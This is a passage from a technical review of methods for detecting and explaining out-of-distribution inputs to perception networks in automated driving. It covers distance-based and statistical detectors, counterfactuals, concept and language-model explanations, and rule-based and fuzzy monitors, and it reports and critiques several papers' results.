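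Yang and colleagues tested the detector on an emergency-braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The training data were 4,488 daytime images with at most slight rain and cars as the only obstacles. The detector reduced this training set to 145 stored images, or to 36 with a looser distance limit.

| Test runs | Runs the detector missed |
|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0 to 2 of 74 |
| Night | 0 of 27 |
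| Fog | 0 of 27 |
| Bikes instead of cars | 0 to 2 of 27 |

The ranges cover four detector settings. The detector raised at most one false alarm in 26 ordinary runs. Without an alarm, the car crashed in all 27 runs with bikes. With 145 stored images, the detector raised an alarm before each of these crashes. Processing each frame took 6 to 21 milliseconds, well within the 50 milliseconds between frames.

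The bikes are the closest parallel to the unfamiliar pedestrian. In an example from these runs, the red pixels cover the cyclist, so an engineer would see at once which object was new. Fog, by contrast, changes pixels all over the frame, so the system would probably suppress the red pixels and show only a training image of a clear road. A knocked camera would probably scatter the red pixels too, but an engineer who compared the frame with its nearest stored image might notice that the horizon had moved.

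Yang and colleagues combine the distance's terms for brightness, contrast and structure into one number. Reporting the terms separately might distinguish fog from nightfall even when the red pixels don't help.

They also tested small racing cars that steer by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The steering network had learned in simulation, where no surface was reflective. On the real track, shiny walls deflected some beams, and the readings suggested open space where there was a wall. With its best setting, the detector predicted 82% of crashes about ten time steps ahead, with a false-prediction rate of 23%. The false assumption was about how walls reflect laser light. An explanation could at most point to the beams with unusual readings, and an engineer would have to work out that the wall was shiny.

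### STOOD-X and its statistical test

*STOOD-X Methodology* (2025) also uses similar training images, but it replaces the density estimate with a statistical test. It works on a trained classifier as follows:

1. Compute the new image's activations and find the 500 most similar training images of the predicted class. Record the 500 distances.
2. For each of these neighbours, record the distances to its own 500 nearest neighbours.
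3. Use the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test to check whether the new image's distances tend to be larger than its neighbours' distances.

The test ranks all the distances by size and checks where the new image's distances fall. Suppose the new image had only three distances, the comparison group had three, and the new image's were the three largest. Chance alone would produce that order one time in 20, so the p-value would be 0.05. STOOD-X uses the p-value as its score and raises an alarm when it is low. The test doesn't require the distances to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

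The paper mistakenly treats the p-value as the likelihood that the image belongs to the training distribution. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the image did belong. The test also assumes independent measurements, but all 500 of the new image's distances are measured from that same image. A score of 2% is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't mean the image has a 2% chance of belonging to the training distribution.

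STOOD-X had the highest AUROC in one of ten comparisons with 11 other detectors. The comparisons used four image collections and five networks, each tested on both similar and very different OOD images. STOOD-X came first with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on OOD images similar to the training data, scoring 81.9% against 80.1% for the next best method. With an older type of network trained on the same collection, it scored 77.7%, against 80.6% for the best method.

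The explanation stage shows the training images nearest to the new image and highlights where their most active features appear, both in the new image and in these neighbours. In one example, the network had wrongly classified a photograph as a fox, with a score of 2%. The feature for a fox's face matched a stone in the middle of the picture, and another feature matched stones in the background, which also appeared in the neighbours. An engineer would learn that the network associates stones with foxes.

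This kind of explanation could have helped with the construction worker whom SMIRK ignored. If the features for a head and legs pointed to his head and legs, as they did in ordinary pedestrians, an engineer would have good reason to think the flagged object was a person. On a traffic cone, the same features would point to unrelated regions. In fog, the features might point to the right parts of a pedestrian while the neighbours all showed clear weather. The engineer would then see that the network still worked for this image, but would have to recognise the fog without help from the explanation. The explanation stage is supported only by two worked examples, which don't test whether it helps users make better decisions.

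### Changing the input until the detector accepts it

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would have ended the alarm. In the three-feature example, raising the contrast of the foggy image by about 1.3 standard deviations would bring the score down to the threshold of 10. Darkening the image by about 2.1 standard deviations would do the same, because low contrast is normal in a dark image, but it would not make the pedestrian easier to see. The change that a counterfactual identifies may therefore end the alarm without making the car safe.

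*Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023) splits the change into two steps to make it easier to read. One step changes features that don't help to tell the classes apart, such as the background, and the other changes features that do, such as the object's shape. In the paper's example, a classifier has learned red triangles and blue circles, so a purple hexagon is unfamiliar in both colour and shape. Changing its colour gives a blue hexagon, which is closer to the training data, and then changing its shape gives a blue circle, which is familiar.

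The method first combines the measurements into a few directions along which the training data vary most. It then searches for the smallest group of these directions from which a simple classifier can predict the class, and treats the rest as the class-irrelevant group. It fits a probability distribution to the training data for each group. Finally, it changes the input until the values in each group, in turn, become probable under that group's distribution.

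In a two-dimensional test, the two classes were centred on (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and an unfamiliar point lay at (0, 2). The vertical coordinate doesn't separate the classes, so the point moved down first and then sideways towards one of the centres. The size of each movement shows how much the corresponding group of features contributed to the alarm.

Keshtmand and colleagues compared the method with three standard ways of generating counterfactuals on five small data sets, four medical and one about wine. The method needed the smallest total change on four of the five. It splits the change into two steps, and a version that used a single step made larger changes on all five data sets.

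Their measure of realism is less convincing. It is the probability that a real data point looks more typical than a counterfactual, and they treat lower values as better. The value would be 50% if counterfactuals were indistinguishable from real data. On the diabetes data it was 5%, so the counterfactuals nearly always looked more typical than real patients.

For an image that is foggy or comes from a knocked camera, most of the change would probably come in the class-irrelevant step. It is harder to predict which step would matter more for an unfamiliar pedestrian. A person in an unusual posture might need a large change in the class-relevant step, but a high-visibility jacket might count as background because it doesn't help to distinguish people from other objects. Keshtmand and colleagues say that their method suits data with few measurements, because it has to search through combinations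 of directions. They did not test it on images.

### Using the distance to a counterfactual as the score

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) builds the detector itself from counterfactuals. It draws on earlier findings that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the boundaries between a classifier's classes. For each class other than the predicted one, the detector finds a counterfactual that the classifier would assign to that class. In the simplest version, this is the nearest such training image. The detector's score is the average distance from the input to these counterfactuals, divided by the input's distance from the training average. Both distances are measured between activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. A low score triggers the alarm.

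They compared the detector with eight others on three image collections. The table gives each detector's rate of missed alarms when it accepts 95% of familiar images. For the new method, each row shows the result of the better version.

| Training images | Stoica and colleagues | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.8% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | 33.6% | 35.0% |

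The large gain was on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Stoica and colleagues suggest that measuring the distance to more class boundaries improves the score. If so, the method may work less well for a network that only separates pedestrians from everything else. Scoring one image took 8.7 milliseconds with 100 classes and about half that with 50, which barely reduced accuracy.

The explanation reuses distances from the detection step to show the nearest training images of the predicted class beside the nearest ones from other classes. In one case, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 mistook an 8 for a 3. The 8 was closer to the training images of 2s than to those of 3s, but it didn't look much like any of the images shown, which suggests a new kind of object. In another case, the network mistook an oddly written 5 for a 0. The nearest images from other classes were 5s that clearly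 resembled it, which suggests a familiar object with an unusual appearance.

These counterfactuals show what would change the predicted class. They are relevant to the alarm because they enter the score, but they don't show the smallest change that would have ended it. In the fog case, an engineer would see pedestrians and empty roads in clear weather, neither of which identifies fog as the cause. The explanation would be more useful for an unfamiliar pedestrian whom the network had classified as background, because ordinary pedestrians might appear among the nearest images of the other class. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the value of the explanations only through individual cases, and they plan user studies.

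### Explaining a shift across many images

Yang and colleagues' moving window combines evidence from several frames, but its alarms don't show which features have changed. An engineer can identify them by comparing recent images with the training images one feature at a time. Suppose 100 images from separate drives each have a contrast one standard deviation below average and are otherwise ordinary. In the three-feature example, each would score about 1.3, far below the threshold of 10. But the average contrast of 100 independent training images would typically vary by only 0.1 standard deviations, so a drop of one standard deviation is overwhelming evidence of a shift. One hundred consecutive frames from one drive would be much weaker evidence because they are so alike.

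Comparing averages can miss a change in how features vary together. If bright images began to have low contrast instead of high, the average brightness and contrast could stay the same. The Shapley contributions would still show the change. Each feature contributes exactly 1 to the score on average over the training images. If the correlation between brightness and contrast changed from 0.5 to −0.5, with the averages and spreads unchanged, brightness and contrast would each contribute about 1.7 on average, and horizon height would still contribute 1.

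The timing of a change can also help explain an alarm. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the same Shapley division to measurements recorded as curves over time, so each contribution belongs to one measurement at one moment. Applied to a whole drive, the method could show that the horizon height became unusual in the fourth minute and stayed unusual in every kind of weather, which would suggest that something had knocked the camera. A loss of contrast that began in a valley and ended on the next hill would suggest fog.

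An increase in unfamiliar pedestrians would be harder to find from average brightness, contrast and horizon height. If a building site opens on the route, construction workers may appear in only a few images and occupy a small part of each, so these averages would barely change. An engineer would do better to collect the flagged patches and look for groups of similar ones.

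## Explaining an alarm by concepts, scene factors and language

Engineers write safety requirements and assumptions in words such as "pedestrian", "rain" and "50 metres". As Hodge and colleagues explain, the operational design domain comes from two documents, one describing the environment and the other the system. An engineer given a map of unfamiliar pixels or a similar training image must still work out which words in those documents apply. Concept-based explanations should make this easier. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as fog or a crouching figure, and that a program can score from a network's internal activations.

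### Rebuilding the detector's score from concepts

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, look for a small set of concepts that is enough to reproduce an OOD detector's behaviour. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of one layer of the classifier, and they represent it by a vector of length 1. The method then works as follows:

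1. Run an image through the classifier as far as the chosen layer, which produces a list of activations for each region of the image.
2. Multiply each list by every concept vector. The results are the concept scores, and there are far fewer of them than there were activations.
3. Use a small neural network to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores alone.
4. Run the rest of the classifier on the rebuilt activations, and let the detector compute its score again.
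5. Compare the new score with the original one.

The rebuilt activations are *g*(φ(*x*)C), where φ(*x*) is the original activations, C is the matrix of concept vectors and *g* is the small network. If the detector behaves the same with the rebuilt activations as with the original ones, the concepts have kept the information it needs.

Choi and colleagues measure this with detection completeness, which is based on AUROC. A detector that scores images at random has an AUROC of 0.5, because it rates the unfamiliar image of a pair as more unfamiliar half the time. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Detection completeness is the share of the detector's advantage over chance that survives the rebuilding:

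completeness = (best AUROC from concepts − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

"Best" means the highest AUROC that any choice of *g* achieves. If the original detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the rebuilt version reaches 0.88, completeness is 0.38/0.40, or 0.95.

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still flag different images, so high completeness doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain a particular alarm. Choi and colleagues therefore also train the concepts to keep the detector's score on each image close to its original value.

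The concepts should also differ clearly between flagged and accepted images, a property that Choi and colleagues call concept separability. Write μ_in and μ_out for the average concept scores of accepted and flagged images, and S_w for the matrix that records how much the scores vary within the two groups. Separability is

J = (μ_out − μ_in)ᵀ S_w⁻¹ (μ_out − μ_in)

For a single concept, J is the squared gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread within the groups. Doubling the gap makes J four times as large, and so does halving every score's distance from its group average.

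Greater separability can make concepts harder to understand. Engineers learn what a concept means by looking at the image patches that match its vector most closely. When Choi and colleagues gave separability a very high weight, far fewer patches matched closely enough to display.

### Which concepts matter

Choi and colleagues again use Shapley values to rank the concepts, but they divide up completeness instead of one image's score. In an invented example, a detector has two concepts for images classified as dolphins. Completeness is 0.6 with the skin concept alone, 0.4 with the sea concept alone and 0.9 with both. The skin concept adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The sea concept's value is 0.35.

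This ranking applies to all images the classifier assigns to one class. To explain a single alarm, an engineer compares the flagged image's scores on the top concepts with the average scores of familiar images from that class that the detector accepted.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, trained on the Animals with Attributes collection. They learned 100 concepts with the help of 30,000 photographs that contained none of these animals. For the final test, they used unfamiliar images from other collections, including Places365, a collection of scenes. The table gives the detection completeness on Places365 for five OOD detectors. The first column of results comes from an earlier method that learns concepts to explain only the classifier.

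| OOD detector | Concepts for the classifier only | Concepts for the classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

For the first detector, training only to preserve the activations and the detector's scores raised completeness from 0.774 to 0.947. Also training for separability raised it to 0.960.

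The classifier-only concepts reproduced at least 97.7% of the classifier's accuracy above chance but lost between a fifth and a third of the detectors' advantage. Concepts that explain why a network reported a pedestrian may therefore leave out much of the reason for the alarm.

In the dolphin example, the two most important concepts looked like dolphin skin and the wavy surface of the sea. The detector flagged images whose concept scores were very different from those of ordinary dolphin pictures. Because the second concept describes the background, a real dolphin in an empty white tank might well raise an alarm.

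Another example resembles the case of the construction worker whom SMIRK ignored. The classifier misclassified a horse as a collie, and the detector flagged the image although horses were in the training data. The image's concept scores were unusual for both collies and horses. The main concepts for horses were a round brown body and a brown oval face, and Choi and colleagues suggest adding horses of other colours to the training data. An engineer could identify a gap in the pedestrian data in the same way.

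### Who names the concepts

The method learns its concepts without labels, so a person must look at the patches that match "concept 90" and decide that they show dolphin skin. The chosen name leads engineers to expect certain behaviour from the detector. If one engineer calls the sea concept "waves" and another calls it "blue background", they will disagree about how the detector should respond to a calm swimming pool.

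The method of Choi and colleagues is also not guaranteed to learn a concept for every condition in the assurance case. It needs a set of OOD images for training, and if none of them shows fog, it is unlikely to learn a fog concept. Altered versions of the familiar images can replace the unrelated photographs. With the Energy detector, completeness was then 0.940, almost the same as before. For the car, engineers could add artificial fog to the images and tilt them. The method also assumes that the detector computes its score from the classifier. SMIRK's autoencoder is separate, so engineers would have to look for concepts in the autoencoder's activations. Choi and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help people.

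*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one image. This sparsity encourages each feature to respond to a single property. The detector compares an image's features with the average features of the predicted class, at several layers, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. GPT-5.5, a model that accepts images and text, names each feature from the training images that activate it most.

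With a vision transformer, the detector averaged an AUROC of 92.4% on eight collections of unfamiliar subjects, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors. With an older type of network, its lead was only 0.3 percentage points.

Karmacharya and colleagues also found that the names of the most active features fitted familiar images more often than images with unfamiliar subjects or altered appearance. The names are therefore less reliable on the images that raise alarms. GPT-5.5 chose the names by looking at familiar images, and in fog a feature named "white curtains" might respond to the pale background. An engineer could treat a poor fit as a further sign that the image is strange, but should not read the name as a description of the scene.

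GPT-5.5 both chose the names and judged whether they fit, and it was told to reject a name only if it clearly didn't apply. Automated judges of explanations can be less reliable than people. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge explanations of whether an image was real or AI-generated. The best model scored 88.76%, while human annotators agreed with each other 98.30% of the time.

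An explanation can also name the features that are missing. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (2026) examines medical images that a classifier assigned to a class with high confidence although the features for that class were almost inactive. A clinical expert described the features that the familiar images shared and noted that the unfamiliar one lacked them. For the car, the equivalent would be "the network reports a pedestrian, but the features for a head and legs are inactive". That would be good reason to doubt the detection, though it wouldn't show whether fog had hidden the head and legs or the object was a traffic cone.

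Engineers can avoid the naming problem by choosing the concepts themselves. A concept bottleneck model predicts these concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Such a model normally needs training images labelled for every concept. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to produce these labels. The bottleneck model needs little memory and runs quickly, so it suits a car better than the vision-language model would. Engineers could also apply logical rules to its concepts.

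A person can correct a wrong concept value while the model is running, as *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes. If the concepts included "fog" and "tilted horizon", an engineer could see both values directly. But a network would still produce those values and might get them wrong on unfamiliar images.

### Tracing an alarm to rain or brightness

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna et al., 2022) starts from properties of the scene that engineers have already named, and aims to let the car choose its response based on the cause of the alarm. In one simulated drive, rain heavier than any in training caused a steering network to drive the car into a wall. If the alarm had identified rain as the cause, the car could have switched to a controller that used radar or lidar instead of the camera.

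Their detector is a β-variational autoencoder. Like SMIRK's autoencoder, it compresses an image and rebuilds it. The compressed version consists of latent variables, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises each variable for departing from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The size of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one variable equals

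KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 4.5 when μ = 3 and σ = 1. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A value somewhat above 1 makes the variables more likely to respond to different properties of the scene, but too high a value removes useful information.

To link variables to properties, Ramakrishna and colleagues grouped simulated scenes so that mainly one property varied within each group. Some scenes had 5%, 40% or 50% rain, and others had brightness settings of 9%, 25% or 40%. They then looked for the variables whose divergence changed most within each group. Variable 2 responded most to rain and variable 25 to brightness.

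During a drive, the system compares each new divergence with those of 2,000 familiar images. If 20 of these have a divergence at least as high, the p-value is 0.01. A run of low p-values over 20 frames increases a running total, and the system raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The system runs this test on the five most informative variables together to detect an unfamiliar scene, and on the rain and brightness variables separately to identify the cause.

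| Change in the scene | General alarm | Rain alarm | Brightness alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no |
| Rain rises from 40% to 60% | yes | yes | no |
| Brightness rises from 25% to 60% | yes | no | yes |
| Both rise above their training range | yes | yes | yes |
| New road, ordinary rain and brightness | yes | no | no |

The system identified the right property in every scene, and on the new road it correctly indicated that neither rain nor brightness was the cause. For individual frames on the new road, the paper gives a precision of 46%, but it calculates precision with the formula usually used for recall, so the figure suggests that the system detected fewer than half of the affected frames. Separate detectors for rain and brightness scored about 1% on the same scene.

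The separation between the variables was also weak. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured it with the mutual information gap, which compares how informative the best and second-best variables are about each property. The chosen autoencoder scored 0.0018 out of a maximum of 1. The same five variables were the most sensitive to both rain and brightness, in a different order. The method still worked on these scenes, but the two properties varied fairly independently in the simulator. If two properties usually change together, one variable may respond to both, and the system then attributes the alarm to both. Fog could easily cause this because it changes brightness and contrast at once.

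The alarm came about 12.6 frames after the change, or roughly one second. The simulated car was moving at 0.5 metres per second, but a car at 70 km/h would travel about 19 metres in that time.

Real photographs were harder to use. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained a second version on four scenes from nuImages, a collection of street images, and linked variables to the amount of traffic and the number of pedestrians. In a sequence of 70 images where either traffic or pedestrians were mostly absent, the general detector flagged 65 images and the pedestrian variable flagged all but the first nine. These results come from a single short sequence, which took considerable work to assemble because the labels were coarse and several properties often changed at once.

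For the car, engineers could link a variable to fog if they had training scenes with different amounts of it. Linking one to the camera angle is harder. The safety argument assumes that the angle never changes, so the autoencoder can't learn how it varies from the training images. A knocked camera would probably raise a general alarm with no named cause, as the new road did. An unfamiliar pedestrian might do the same. Engineers could add tilted images to the autoencoder's training data, but the detector might then treat a tilted view as familiar.

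### Asking a language model

A vision-language model doesn't need a separate variable for every condition. Some OOD detectors already use such a model, such as CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors that can be compared. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) explains that a detector can compare an image with written descriptions of the familiar categories, and that some detectors add descriptions of unfamiliar ones. If engineers added "a road in thick fog" to the descriptions of unfamiliar categories, its match with the image would affect the score, so a close match would help explain the alarm as well as describe the scene.

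Asking a general model what is unusual about an image is less useful, because its answer depends on its own training. *OODBench* (2026) points out that whether data are OOD depends on the model, and that the boundary is ill-defined for large vision-language models. A model trained on images from across the internet was probably trained on fog, even if the pedestrian detector was not.

These models also have gaps. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) combined a vision model and a language model that each recognised certain concepts, such as zebras. The combined model failed on these concepts when the adapter connecting its two parts had been trained without them. A vision-language model might therefore fail to name a rare object that its vision part had recognised.

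In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) tested how often a language model correctly identifies the cause of an image's low competency score. The score estimates how likely a classifier is to be correct. It multiplies the classifier's highest class probability by the estimated probability that the image is familiar, which depends on an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They made 600 low-scoring images of a simulated lunar landscape and 600 of German speed-limit signs, covering six causes with 100 images per cause in each set. One cause was an unfamiliar object, which was an astronaut or a structure in the lunar images and a 20 km/h sign in the speed-limit images.

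A version of Llama 3.2 received a description of the training data and the scoring method, and had to explain why the score was low. In a second test, the model also received a counterfactual image meant to have a high score. The table uses counterfactuals that the autoencoder generated from the most similar familiar example. Each entry is the percentage of explanations that named the right cause.

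| Cause | Lunar, image alone | Lunar, with counterfactual | Signs, image alone | Signs, with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | 8 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 1 | 7 | 4 | 12 |
| Contrast | 6 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Saturation | 1 | 14 | 0 | 11 |
| Noise | 6 | 82 | 10 | 70 |
| Pixelation | 91 | 87 | 98 | 81 |
| Average | 19 | 37 | 19 | 29 |

With the image alone, the average accuracies are barely above the 17% that a model would get by always answering "pixelation". The counterfactuals helped most with noise, much less with contrast (the property most relevant to fog), and not at all with the unfamiliar sign. The model also invented details and sometimes reversed the reason for the alarm, which in fog would mean blaming too much contrast.

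Pohland and Tomlin then trained the model on a few thousand images paired with correct explanations. Its average accuracy rose to 98% on the lunar images and almost 100% on the signs, even without counterfactuals. Engineers who can list the likely causes and produce examples of each could therefore get accurate explanations. But the test used the same six causes as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would explain an alarm with a different cause. For example, a model trained only on fog, tilted cameras and unfamiliar pedestrians might attribute an alarm caused by a dirty lens to one of those three.

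### Describing the scene and explaining the score

The trained model's success without counterfactuals also leaves open whether it was explaining the score or only describing the image. It could have learned to recognise noise or high brightness directly from the image, without using any information about the score. Pohland and Tomlin had lowered each test image's score by changing one property, so a good description of the image would usually name the cause of the low score too.

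A road scene may contain several unusual things at once. Suppose a construction worker in a yellow jacket crosses a foggy road, and two detectors each raise an alarm. One scores the whole image and responds to the fog, while the other scores the patch around the worker and responds to the jacket. A language model that receives only the image would explain both alarms the same way, for example with "A worker in a yellow jacket is crossing a foggy road." This description would be true, but it would not identify what triggered either alarm.

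A correct diagnosis accurately describes what has changed in the world or the system, while a faithful explanation describes what the detector used, whether or not the detector was right. The sentence about the worker contains a correct diagnosis, which may be enough for a car that needs to slow down in fog. Engineers need a faithful explanation if they want to know whether the detector will respond to the next foggy road.

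A language model can help with the second task if it receives information about how the score was calculated. In the earlier three-feature example, low contrast contributed 15 of the score's 21 points in fog. A language model could turn these figures into a sentence. A fixed template, such as "Alarm: contrast unusually low for this brightness", could do the same with no risk of inventing details.

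That risk is greatest for a remote operator who receives only text. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) warns that people tend to rely too heavily on a vision-language model's explanations when they cannot see the image. If the text gave fog as the cause of an alarm when the actual cause was a knocked camera, the operator might wait for the weather to clear and then let the car continue with a faulty view of the road.

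## Monitors that state which condition failed

Engineers can avoid having to explain an alarm afterwards by building the monitor from conditions that people can read. When a condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm and reports that condition. The simplest condition is a limit on a measurement. If the car had an instrument for visibility, the monitor could compare each reading with the 100-metre minimum in the safety argument and report "visibility 60 m, minimum 100 m". Conditions about the contents of an image are harder to check because no instrument measures them directly.

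### A rule for stop signs

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, use networks to recognise concepts in an image and a logic program to check whether those concepts fit together. One of their tests uses German traffic signs, because traffic regulations fix each sign's colour and shape. Three separate networks predict the type of sign, its colour and its shape. The rule for a stop sign is

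is_a(*z*, stop sign) → has_colour(*z*, red) ∧ has_shape(*z*, octagon)

where *z* stands for the three predictions, the arrow means "implies" and ∧ means "and". Anything that the type network calls a stop sign must therefore be red and octagonal. Each of the 43 types of sign has a rule like this. The networks can produce 1,720 combinations of type, colour and shape, of which only 43 satisfy the rules. Any other combination raises an alarm.

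In one example, the type network classified an unrelated picture as a priority-road sign with 100% confidence. A German priority-road sign is a yellow square, but the colour network reported red, so the monitor rejected the prediction for breaking the colour rule. In another example, the type network mistook a partly hidden real sign for a "keep right" sign, which is a blue circle. The other networks correctly reported a yellow square, so the monitor rejected this prediction too. This rejection counts as a false alarm in a test of OOD detection because the sign was familiar, but Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success because the prediction was wrong.

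A broken rule shows that the networks disagree, but not which one is wrong. The networks can also agree about an object that isn't a sign. Kirchheim and colleagues therefore also compute a conventional OOD score from the networks' confidence when an image satisfies the rules. An extended version adds a fourth network, trained on example OOD images, to decide whether the image shows a sign. This network caught a yellow square that the others had accepted as a priority-road sign, but it failed on another unrelated picture, which all four networks took for a blue, circular sign.

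For the car, a similar rule could check the camera angle by comparing the image with a radar reading:

is_a(*z*, pedestrian) → feet_position(*z*) matches radar_distance(*z*)

Suppose the camera points straight ahead from 1.2 metres above a flat road. The feet of a pedestrian 40 metres away appear 1.7 degrees below the centre of the image. If a knock tilts the camera down by 2 degrees, the feet appear 0.3 degrees above the centre, which is impossible for someone standing on a flat road when the camera is level. A slope or a wrong radar reading could also break the rule, but if the rule fails for every pedestrian on every road, the camera is the likely cause. Kirchheim and colleagues tested only concepts with a fixed list of values, but they point out that Prolog, the logic language they used, can also check numerical ranges.

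### Strict rules and imperfect networks

Kirchheim and colleagues also ran tests on photographs of primates and fruit. The table gives each detector's AUROC as a percentage. "Network scores alone" averages the networks' OOD scores without using the rules.

| Detector | Traffic signs | Primates | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.08 | 73.90 | 74.55 |
| Network scores alone | 99.77 | 95.89 | 98.19 |
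| Rules and network scores | 99.85 | 92.19 | 98.51 |
| Rules, scores and example OOD images | 99.94 | 94.35 | 99.91 |
| Best detector of another kind | 99.70 | 99.59 | 99.94 |

For a detector with only a yes-or-no output, AUROC is the average of the share of unfamiliar images it flags and the share of familiar images it accepts. If the rules alone accepted nearly all real signs, they flagged only about three-quarters of the unrelated images. They would have flagged 97.5% if the networks' predictions for those images had been independent and evenly spread, because such predictions satisfy the rules once in 40 times. The actual predictions were evidently far from independent and evenly spread.

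Adding the rules to the network scores improved results slightly for signs and fruit but worsened them for primates. The primate rules come from a hierarchy of categories in which a gibbon is a lesser ape, a lesser ape is an ape, and an ape is not a monkey. Eight networks have to agree. Of the familiar images that the monitor rejected, 46.8% were misclassified, compared with 18.6% of all familiar images. A broken rule was therefore a useful sign of an error, but more than half of these rejected images were classified correctly, presumably because one of the other networks was wrong.

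This problem grows with the number of concepts. If each network is correct on 98% of images and their errors are independent, three networks are all correct on 94% of images, and ten on only 82%. Kirchheim and colleagues argue that extra concepts and rules tend to make a system less usable but not less safe, because a new rule can never cause the monitor to accept a combination it previously rejected. Their argument holds only where rejection is safe. SMIRK discards a rejected detection and doesn't brake, so extra rules could make it ignore more pedestrians.

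Kirchheim and colleagues concede that strict logic may be too inflexible because it ignores the networks' uncertainty. If the colour network predicts that a sign is red, the prediction violates the priority-road rule equally whether its confidence is 51% or 99%. They suggest adding probabilities to the reasoning.

A safety assessor can read the rules and look for gaps, and engineers can change a rule without retraining the networks. Traffic signs suit this approach especially well because their colours and shapes are prescribed. Every German stop sign is red, for example, so nobody has to label the colours by hand. Pedestrians have no prescribed colour or shape, and a rule requiring visible legs would fail whenever someone stood behind a parked car.

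### Learning readable rules from a detector's errors

Rules can also match a situation by degree, and a program can learn them from data. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn rules that link outside conditions to the errors of an object detector. They describe each street image by its weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and clearness, and by whether it is blurry or low in contrast. The monitor then learns as follows:

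1. Run the object detector on a labelled image. Record 1 if it missed an object and 0 if it didn't.
2. Find the group of earlier images with the most similar conditions. If no group is close enough, start a new one.
3. Update the group's average conditions and spread, along with a formula that predicts errors from the conditions.
4. Merge or remove groups that contribute little to the predictions.

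Each group becomes a rule of the form "if the conditions are close to this group's average, then expect this error value". Write *o* for the conditions of a new image, *p* for the group's average and σ for its spread. The degree to which the image belongs to the group is

μ(*o*) = 1 / (1 + ‖*o* − *p*‖²/σ²)

This equals 1 at the group's average and 0.5 at a distance of one spread.

An invented example shows how the rules fire when contrast is the only condition. The detector missed objects in two hazy images with contrasts of 1 and 3, so the hazy group has an average of 2 and a spread of 1. It missed nothing in two clear images with contrasts of 4 and 6, so the clear group has an average of 5 and the same spread. To keep the arithmetic simple, the hazy rule always predicts 1 and the clear rule always predicts 0.

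A new image with a contrast of 3 belongs to the hazy group to degree 0.5 and to the clear group to degree 0.2. Fuzzy systems of this type average the rules' predictions, weighted by these degrees, which gives 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If the monitor raises an alarm above 0.5, it flags the image, and the hazy rule is the reason. An image with a contrast of 4 would score about 0.29 and pass.

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images of driving scenes from the BDD100K dataset. It found ten groups and marked two as unreliable, a dark city street at night in clear weather and a city street on an overcast day. The team used the groups to write an operational design domain in a standard format. The domain allows clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather, leaves out rain and fog, and excludes the two unreliable groups.

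These exclusions are easy to read but hard to apply because each gives one exact value for brightness, contrast and clearness instead of a range. Salvi and colleagues also acknowledge that a single example may represent its group poorly. An engineer would learn from the overcast exclusion when to expect errors, but would still have to find their cause.

The team then compared the monitor with four others on test images inside this domain. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed an object in it. Each entry is a percentage of all the test images.

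| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 19.4 | 23.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5 | 29.0 | 20.8 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 39.7 | 1.4 |

Errors caught and errors missed should add up to the same total for every monitor, because the errors all come from the same detector. The totals range from about 40% to 47%, so the comparison is only rough.

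The fuzzy monitor rejected the fewest correct outputs but also caught the fewest errors, about 4% of the total. Its rare alarms were somewhat informative, since the detector had made an error on 55% of the images that triggered one, compared with about 41% of all images. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small safety gain to the domain, which they say already excludes the unreliable conditions and so leaves little for a monitor to improve. But the detector still made errors on about two-fifths of the images inside the domain, so a monitor had many errors to catch.

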